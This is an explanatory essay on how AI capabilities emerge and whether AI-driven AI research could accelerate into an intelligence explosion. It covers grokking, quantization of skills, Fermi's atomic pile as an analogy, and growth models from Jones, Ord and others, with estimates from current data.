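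This account meets the test for a causal explanation, because researchers can intervene and see what changes. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that did arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that a theory of competition between memorising and general solutions correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general method it had learned.

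Language models go through at least one similar change. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier appearance of the current fragment of text and copies what came next. If "Anna" was followed by "Kowalska" on the first page, it favours "Kowalska" when "Anna" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads formed within a short window of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. No change in the training procedure was scheduled for that window, and the same thing happened when the researchers trained some small models on different text. After this window, the models were worse at predicting text that departed from an earlier pattern, as expected if they were copying. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous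 internal measures, which all-or-nothing scoring can't explain.

These changes are real, but they happen as a network of fixed size trains for longer, not as developers build larger networks. Power and colleagues also found that with more data, scores on seen and unseen equations rose at closer to the same time. Du and colleagues note that large language models usually underfit their training text as a whole, so a long period of memorising followed by a sudden improvement is less likely to be typical of them.

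### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the best candidate for a mechanism that connects the smooth curve to the jumps. Under this model, predicting text requires an enormous number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. Training teaches the most often used skills first, because they reduce the average error most.

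The model also assumes that the frequency of use follows a power law. The $k$-th most common skill is relevant to a share of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each skill reduces the error by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable error left after a network has learned $n$ skills comes from all the rarer ones:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

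If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large has room for ten times as many skills, and the error follows a scaling law, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. With that exponent, learning ten times as many skills reduces the error by only 17 per cent, because the new skills are rarely useful. A test of one new skill would show it appear suddenly, while the average error barely changed. This could also explain GPT-3's arithmetic, if addition depends on a few skills and ordinary text depends on a vast number.

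Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input consisted of a subtask label and 100 binary digits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among the three digits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. The most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. As the researchers added data or neurons, the average error fell smoothly, but the error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest.

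This shows that the mechanism can work, but the data were designed to suit it. The evidence from the Pythia models is mixed. For some fragments of text, the error dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the fragments with gradual improvement depend on several skills at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp drop supports it and a gradual one can be attributed to multiple skills. The largest Pythia model also did not lie on the fitted curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent.

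*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model gives accurate exponents for network size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with longer training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a joint law for network size and the amount of unique text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger network needs new text to benefit fully from its size.

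Chance may also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In the artificial task, results varied more erratically with network size than with the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting parameters influence which skills it learns. If so, two networks of the same size could differ on a skill near the limit of what they can learn. Researchers who train only one model of each size could then mistake a chance difference between models for a threshold size at which the skill appears.

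### Predicting abilities in advance

Under the quantization model, predicting a new ability would require knowing which skills it depends on, how often they appear in the training data, and how much room each takes up in the network. Developers could also test whether adding many examples of a rare skill lets a smaller network learn it, as it should under the model. But Michaud and colleagues could only tentatively sort a language model's behaviour into skills, and no one has a list of the skills an AI would need to design an experiment.

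Internal measurements have a similar limitation. Nanda and colleagues could track the growth of the rotation method because they had already reverse-engineered a finished network. The 2026 review says that researchers still typically derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. This lets them explain a jump afterwards, but it gives no warning of the first one. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend giving partial credit and using tests large enough to detect rare successes, which is more immediately practical but works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

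### What a sudden ability would mean for takeoff

A model can improve suddenly on one task without a sudden improvement in its general capability. On a plain average of 41 tests, a model that went from zero to a perfect score on one test would gain less than two and a half percentage points. If abilities appear separately, a general measure becomes smoother as it covers more of them. The evidence for sudden abilities is therefore compatible with smooth progress towards an intelligence explosion.

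The exception would be a threshold in the ability to do AI research, because crossing it would speed up everything else. Research projects are long chains of steps, and some mistakes ruin the whole result. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it would complete 37 per cent of projects without help. At 99.9 per cent, it would complete 90 per cent. A seemingly small improvement in reliability could therefore reduce the share of projects that need human help from most to very few.

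But this threshold differs between projects. Short projects become possible before long ones, and people can correct a mistake halfway through instead of throwing away the work. If software can check the result, an AI can also make many attempts. A 0.1 per cent chance of success becomes 63 per cent over 1,000 independent attempts, and an 11 per cent chance becomes 90 per cent over 20. A company can do this with a short program, but not with an experiment that takes a month and thousands of chips. This suggests that AI would automate research piece by piece, starting with the parts that software can check. Genewein and colleagues similarly think that a series of large changes may be a better description than a single step at human-level AI.

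A single large threshold would require one skill that nearly all research depends on and that current models lack. There is some precedent for a skill that affects many tasks at once. Krakauer and colleagues mention a proposal that many of the early jumps came from larger models' growing ability to learn from examples in a prompt, combined with training to follow instructions. In research, a similar skill might be noticing when one's own results are wrong. Nobody has shown that more scale would produce such a skill, or that it would appear suddenly.

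### The proposed introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that that missing skill may be "introspection", the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose modifications. They draw on von Neumann's idea that machines need a minimum complexity before they can build their equals. Similarly, they suggest, AI systems need introspection before they can keep improving themselves without help, and below that threshold improvement would stall or reverse.

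Their argument starts from a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene. If $f$ is any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program $e$ that computes exactly the same thing as its transformed version $f(e)$. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure with three parts. The first, $f_T$, simulates a program for at most $T$ steps. The second, $V$, evaluates what happened, and the third, $M$, modifies the program's code accordingly. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program $\omega$ that applies the whole procedure to its own code:

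$$\varphi_{\omega} \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

Here $\varphi_\omega$ stands for what program $\omega$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that the two sides give the same results.

The theorem does not guarantee that a program's changes to itself make it better. $M$ and $V$ can be any procedures that always finish, including bad ones, so the theorem also guarantees that there are programs that examine themselves and make themselves worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable program can eventually turn itself into any other program, but in one supporting lemma it does so by going through every possible string of symbols in order, with an evaluator that accepts them all. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement, and they state that reaching the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

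Zhang and colleagues take all their evidence about real systems from other people's studies. In some of these, models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds. The studies conflict on whether models have special access to their own workings. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, while another found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They have no measure of how close a model is to the threshold, and they leave open whether the transition would be sharp or gradual. The paper provides a definition, a conjecture and some theorems about idealised programs, but no evidence that a real AI system will suddenly begin to improve itself.

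It is also unclear whether scale would help a system cross the threshold. Their simplest example of a program that contains its own description is one line of Python that prints itself, while a larger neural network has more of itself to describe.

An intelligence explosion might not need this kind of introspection. Zhang and colleagues consider a system that can modify every part of itself without outside help. An AI that does research at a company can instead change the training code or the data, train a new network, and score it on tests that people wrote. It doesn't need a description of its own billions of parameters, just as human researchers have built better AI systems without a detailed model of their own brains.

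## When AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining

A company that uses its AI systems to build their successors has a feedback loop. Premise 3 of the scaling argument is that once the systems are capable enough, this loop keeps progress accelerating. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and how fast progress accelerates depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In 1942, physicists had to answer the same two questions about neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction.

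### The atomic pile

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, part of his 2008 debate with Hanson, tells the story of Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons from one split that split another atom. Adding uranium raised $k$, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered $k$.

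A few uranium atoms split without being hit, so the pile always contains some neutrons. If they supply $S$ neutrons per generation and $k$ is below 1, the total settles at

$$S(1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

That is 10 times the supply when $k$ is 0.9, 100 times when it is 0.99, and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. When $k$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit. On 2 December 1942, an assistant pulled out the last cadmium rod in stages. Each time, the pen recording the radiation rose and levelled off, as Fermi expected. At 3.25 pm he ordered the rod out another 12 inches and said that this time the pen would keep climbing.

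The pile's chain reaction did become self-sustaining. The Nuclear Museum gives $k$ as 1.0006. According to Yudkowsky, the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* reports no sign of levelling off in that time. Fourteen doublings would multiply the radiation about 16,000 times, the figure given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pile's power was still only about half a watt, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

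The reaction grew slowly because some neutrons come out late. More than 99 per cent are "prompt" neutrons, which appear as soon as the atom splits, but about 0.65 per cent appear only when its fragments decay. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next split, and a delayed one takes around 13 seconds on average. The average over all neutrons is about 0.085 seconds, nearly all of it due to the delayed ones. When $k$ is 1.0006, a doubling takes

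$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1{,}155 \text{ generations}$$

or about 100 seconds, which is reasonably close to the two minutes Yudkowsky reports.

Prompt neutrons alone gave a $k$ of about 0.994, so without the delayed ones the reaction would have died out. If Fermi had raised $k$ by roughly another 0.65 per cent, prompt neutrons alone would have kept it growing. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts the doubling time in that case at a tenth of a second. With a thousandth of a second per generation, it would be a little over one second. Either way, the shorter time between generations would have left the people in the room seconds to react instead of many minutes.

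Yudkowsky argued that someone who only extrapolated from the first 56 layers would have seen nothing special about the 57th. Fermi, however, had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between the two. A commenter replied that this was a good argument for trusting whoever had a model, but that Yudkowsky had not yet produced one.

He did explain that the comparison is inexact, because each neutron does the same thing as the last, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. The uranium in the pile also stays almost the same as the neutrons multiply, so the multiplication factor $k$ barely changes. An AI that improves AI research changes its own multiplication factor, which can rise as the AI gets better at research or fall as the remaining improvements get harder to find. A theory of an intelligence explosion has to include both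 effects.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. In 2013 Yudkowsky used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much better the AI gets for each unit of thinking it uses this way, the quantity he thought mattered most. He described three possibilities for these returns.

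In the "intelligence fizzle", an AI gets very poor returns from working on itself. For example, $w$ units of work might improve it by only $\log w$. If it reinvests the gain, the total improvement becomes $\log(w + \log w)$, and so on. For 1,000 units of work, using natural logarithms, the total improvement after each round is 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so almost all of it comes from the first round.

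In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, the returns on reinvested discoveries are slightly better than break-even, as they seem to be for the world economy. Billions of clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades, producing roughly exponential growth. AI would gradually raise the growth rate as it took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes something like this view to Hanson.

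In an "intelligence explosion", an AI quickly gets large returns from rewriting its own software or taking over more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile that can sustain a chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases immediately. He argues that people progressed from farming to computers without enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons, so an AI that can do the equivalent should progress much faster. This is a reason to expect higher returns than people get, but it doesn't show that they are high enough to make AI improvement self-sustaining.

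He also suggested a way to test for recursion. People kept telling him that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He didn't know the answers, but these are the right questions for a causal account because they are about how changing one input would affect the output.

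Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that economists rarely measured how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one. Readers told him about endogenous growth theory, which studies how an economy produces its own technical progress. Most recent models of AI improving AI start from an equation in that field.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain technical progress in general. When people apply it to AI, $A$ usually stands for algorithmic efficiency and $L$ for the amount of research labour. The rate at which $A$ improves, written $\dot{A}$, is

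$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

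$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If the number of researchers stays the same and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows as $A$ rises. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown at a steady rate because the number of researchers had kept increasing.

AI could supply that growing workforce. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, $C$. If an AI becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Research labour is then $L = CA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

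$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce gets $2^{\lambda}$ times as much done in the same time, but the next doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much work. Each doubling is therefore quicker than the last if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

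For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before (a factor of $2^{-0.2}$). If the first takes 12 months, the next two take about 10.4 and 9.1. Because the intervals shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to 7.7 years, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

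The result depends on AI doing all the research. While people still do most of it, doubling the AI's efficiency increases total research labour by much less than a factor of two, so the feedback is weaker. The result also assumes that copies of an AI can replace every kind of research labour.

### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject often summarise the feedback in a single number, $r$, with a threshold of 1. Unfortunately, they don't all mean the same thing by it. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses $r$ for the exponent on $A$:

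$$r_{\text{Ord}} = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

The researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use $r$ for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. In Jones's model, if research labour grows at a steady rate $n$, efficiency can grow at a steady rate $g$ only if $\lambda n = \beta g$. Efficiency therefore doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times for each doubling of effort, so

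$$r_{\text{Eth–Davidson}} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the "return to R&D". Both versions of $r$ pass 1 when $\lambda$ passes $\beta$, so they agree on whether growth accelerates. They disagree about how much, as these made-up values show:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Eth and Davidson's $r$ | Ord's $r$ | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7% less time than the last |
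| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% less |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 19% less |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 15% more |

To convert one into the other, a reader needs to know $\beta$:

$$r_{\text{Ord}} = 1 + \beta\,(r_{\text{Eth–Davidson}} - 1)$$

A reader who mistook Eth and Davidson's 1.5 for Ord's exponent would expect each doubling to take 29 per cent less time than the last, which is much too large a reduction for any of these cases.

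### Adding up the feedback loops

Jones's equation has one route from better algorithms to more research, but in practice there are several. Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing such routes: one kind of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. If each such link is drawn as an arrow, the arrows can form cycles, and a set of tools improves fastest when its cycles are short and each tool strongly aids the next. He thought these bursts of improvement usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in history had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

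Cunningham and colleagues assign each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the loop strengths. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining: progress keeps speeding up with no additional people or chips.

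Their basic model of AI has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly change how quickly researchers find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms has a direct effect of 0.3 per cent on the rate of discovery. It also makes AI 1.2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The total is

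$$0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.9$$

Discovery is now 0.9 per cent faster, but the algorithms are already 1 per cent better, so each new discovery is a slightly smaller fraction of what the company already has. The percentage growth rate falls, and acceleration fizzles out. If the same improvement made AI 1.6 per cent more capable, the total would be

$$0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.6 = 1.1$$

and growth would accelerate. The result of substituting AI labour into Jones's equation is a special case, with a direct loop of $1-\beta$ and a labour loop of $\lambda$.

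The units of capability cancel out in this method. If a different test made every percentage gain in capability look twice as large, the 1.2 would become 2.4, but the 0.5 would become 0.25, and their product would still be 0.6. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the loop without agreeing on a single correct scale of machine intelligence, provided they use the same scale for both arrows.

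The atomic pile is a misleading guide to this threshold, because a chain reaction with $k$ below 1 dies out without new neutrons, while an AI programme with a total elasticity of 0.9 keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes 12.9 months at an elasticity of 0.9 and 11.2 months at 1.1. The tenth takes 22 months at 0.9 and 6 months at 1.1. Neither curve contains a jump, and people would need to measure progress quite accurately to tell early on which one they were following.

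### When the arrows change

The elasticities can change, so a total above 1 can fall back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of the research than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Even if AI research on the first process keeps accelerating, overall efficiency can't more than double until someone improves the second. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

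A shortage of another input also weakens an arrow. More capable AI may produce many more ideas for experiments, but the ideas won't speed up discovery much if the company has no spare chips to test them. Premise 4 of the scaling argument, that no other input limits the loop, is therefore a claim that the elasticities in premise 3 won't fall as AI improves.

The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from those that customers pay for. In another version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that affect economic output. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so progress on tasks that software can easily check, such as making code run faster, could accelerate while AI remained mediocre at many ordinary jobs.

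Other loops run through money. Better AI earns more revenue, and the company can use it to buy chips for training and experiments. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose that 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.1 per cent, and that the company's computing power eventually rises in proportion. Suppose also that 1 per cent more training computation improves capability by 1.2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more computation for research speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. To combine loops that build up different things, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition. They divide the loops that pass through algorithms by 1 minus the direct effect, here 0.7, and keep the threshold at 1:

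$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.2}{0.7} + 0.1 \times 1.2 + \frac{1.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.86 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 1.05$$

The first term is the software loop, which is too weak to sustain acceleration alone. The second and third terms are the loops through training chips and research chips, and they bring the total above 1.

In Fermi's pile, the prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction. The delayed neutrons made up the difference, so the reaction grew at their slow pace. Loops that depend on sales and chip factories are like the delayed neutrons. If AI progress needs them to get past 1, it can accelerate only as fast as companies can raise money and manufacturers can build chips, which would give people years to respond. If the software loop is above 1 by itself, they might have much less time.

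### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Jones's equation, any exponent above 1 gives growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for it. A model with singular growth also predicts much more dramatic growth before that date than one without it.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. His main example is

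$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

The percentage growth rate is now $\log A$, which keeps rising as $A$ rises. If $x$ is the natural logarithm of $A$, the equation becomes $\dot{x} = x$, so the logarithm grows exponentially. If $A$ starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, $A$ would be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, $10^8$ after three and $10^{16}$ after four. $A$ grows extremely fast but is still finite on every date.

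To find out whether growth of the form $\dot{A} = f(A)$ is singular, Ord adds up the time it takes to climb from the starting value $A_0$ to infinity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If $f(A)$ stays positive and the total is finite, the model has a singularity. The total is finite when $f(A) = A^{1.001}$ and infinite when $f(A) = A \log A$.

An equation like $A \log A$ could describe a population of $A$ AI researchers, each of whom gets slightly more done as the population grows because they learn from one another. Ray Kurzweil considered this form more plausible than the singular ones because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But in these continuous equations, growth is faster than exponential without being singular only if the equation falls in the very narrow range between $A$ and $A$ raised to any power above 1. Slightly stronger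 diminishing returns would rule out this kind of growth.

### Generation time

Jones's equation and similar ones treat improvement as continuous, as if each new idea immediately improved the AI doing the research. But a company has to find improvements, then train, test and deploy a new model before that model can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions.

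Growth with a fixed generation time is never singular, no matter how large the steps get, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity. The continuous equation $\dot{A} = A^2$, starting from 1 and with time in years, reaches infinity after one year. If an AI instead gains $A^2$ only at the end of each year, it reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still much faster than exponential growth.

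To reach infinity by a certain date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many cycles before it. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it produces, Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Both conditions are necessary. The first means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and the second means that the improvements add up to more than any fixed amount.

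Ord gives two examples. In the first, the cycles last $1$, $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac14$ and so on, and each multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. $A$ soon becomes too large to write out, but the cycle lengths have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. In the second, the $n$th cycle lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. These improvements grow without limit while the cycle lengths add up to about 101 units of time, so $A$ reaches infinity within that time, even though each cycle improves it far less than in the first example.

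This changes the significance of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligent systems can build proportionately more intelligent successors. Suppose each system is 10 per cent more capable than the one before. If every generation takes a year, capability grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the same gains produce a singularity within ten years. Good's argument is about whether each machine can build a better one, not how long that takes.

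### Solomonoff's series

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, built an explosion out of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. When the computers are twice as fast, the researchers need half as long for the next doubling:

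$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years, the computers in the model are infinitely fast.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the improvement doesn't have to be exponential. The generation times still have a finite sum if the machines of the $n$th generation are $n^2$ times as fast as the first, but not if they are only $n$ times as fast.

Ord lists several reasons why this wouldn't work in practice. Sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more researchers and money, so the work does not stay the same from one doubling to the next. There are also physical limits on computer speed. Above all, a faster mind still has to wait for the factory to make the new chips.

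Even a modest minimum generation time removes the singularity from Solomonoff's model, but it wouldn't by itself make an explosion slow. Suppose each doubling must take at least a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles once a month. At 48 months, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, they are 64 times as fast as at the start. Over the following year, their speed would increase more than 4,000-fold.

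How long each loop of AI improving AI takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that it takes decades to replace today's most advanced chip-making process, months to improve training methods, and seconds to change the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its instructions and tools. An AI could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly because the model inside would stay the same. The shortest loops are therefore not much use unless the longer ones speed up as well.

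### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If each cycle improves AI by a roughly constant percentage, he finds it quite plausible that progress would go through four phases. It would start out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time couldn't fall any further, growth would be exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI would approach some ceiling and progress would level off.

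An intelligence explosion could stop well below the highest possible intelligence. A company might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, even though a quite different technology would allow much more capable AI. It might also run out of data on subjects that people rarely write about. An explosion that stalled for one of these reasons could still leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others.

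An intelligence explosion also doesn't need a total elasticity above 1, if the phrase means only that years of progress take months. Suppose full automation made research ten times as fast overnight, but the total elasticity was only 0.9. If efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, the next doubling would take 1.2 months, and each one after that would take 7 per cent longer than the last. The company would get nearly eight doublings in the first year, and efficiency would have to improve ten-billion-fold before progress slowed to its old pace. A company with a total elasticity of 1.1 but no initial speed-up would take more than 13 years to cut its doubling time from 12 months to 1.2. Whether the total elasticity is above 1 determines whether growth keeps accelerating in the long run, but the size of the initial speed-up may matter more in the first few years.

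### What the models explain

These models provide a causal account of acceleration, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. Anyone who knows the elasticities can predict what happens if one of these steps changes. For instance, if the supply of chips stops growing, the loops through money stop contributing, and progress keeps accelerating only if the software loop is above 1 without them. If better algorithms also work only with more computation, they raise capability less, and the software loop can't sustain acceleration either.

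The models mostly predict a steep but continuous curve. A small change in an elasticity, even one that takes the total past 1, bends the curve gradually. The pace of research jumps only if something else in the model jumps first, such as the share of research that AI can do without help, and nothing in the models causes such a jump. Anyone who expects a sudden explosion therefore needs a further argument, such as Byrnes's that someone will discover a much better learning algorithm.

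Most of the models also leave out increases in intelligence. When $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, doubling it lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but they are no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also make its successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was a better use of its effort.

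This is reasonable if the AI is already good enough to do all the research, as these models assume. If it can't choose a promising research direction, a million copies may not be able to either. Ord similarly argues that infinite computation would solve many problems but might not produce an AI that does well at tasks where no software can check the answer. The efficiency models also give no way to calculate how much better a more intelligent researcher would be at making the next one more intelligent, the step Good relied on. In 2010, Anders Sandberg surveyed the mathematical models of the singularity and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Sixteen years later, Ord still describes modelling an actual intelligence explosion as an important gap.

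## How strong the feedback is in AI research today

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on a few quantities that companies mostly keep private. Outsiders have estimated them from headcounts, salaries, chip prices and benchmark scores. In November 2026, METR added an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data, which its staff had spent eleven weeks examining.

### Returns to software research

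If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating as long as Eth and Davidson's $r$ (software doublings per doubling of research effort) stayed above 1. Epoch AI (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) both estimated $r$ from the history of software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the direct effect of better algorithms on further discovery has an elasticity below 1. With fixed numbers of researchers and chips, percentage growth would therefore slow, and any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from the labour that AI adds. It is less clear whether that labour would be enough. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) take Epoch AI's results to mean that it might be, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by type of software.

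Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, $r$ is simply one growth rate divided by another:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ the growth rate of research effort, which is the average growth of the inputs weighted by what companies spend on each. Some of the figures they collect allow a rough calculation. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model. Taking 2.5-fold for staff,

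$$g_R \approx \tfrac13 \ln 2.5 + \tfrac23 \ln 3.3 \approx 1.10$$

which means that effort roughly tripled each year. If efficiency also tripled each year, $r$ is 1.0, exactly on the threshold. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold it is 2.1, and at the two ends of Ho's 80 per cent range it is 0.6 and 3.6. The calculation also uses the world's chips as a stand-in for the chips that companies devote to research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data at all on how much computation companies spend running AI researchers. So the public record can't tell us which side of the threshold AI research is on, even before anyone asks whether AI can really replace the people.

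### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and keeps all its research chips busy. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no more chips. The extra labour might partly make up for the lack of extra chips, because researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and test ideas on small models. In that case, labour and computing are substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a large run before anyone knows whether it works, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips, and labour and computing are complements.

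Economists describe the range between these cases with a single formula. Let $L$ be research labour and $K$ the computation for experiments, both set to 1 at the start and equally important. Effective research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With $K$ held at 1, more labour has these effects:

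| $\sigma$ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | no ceiling |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
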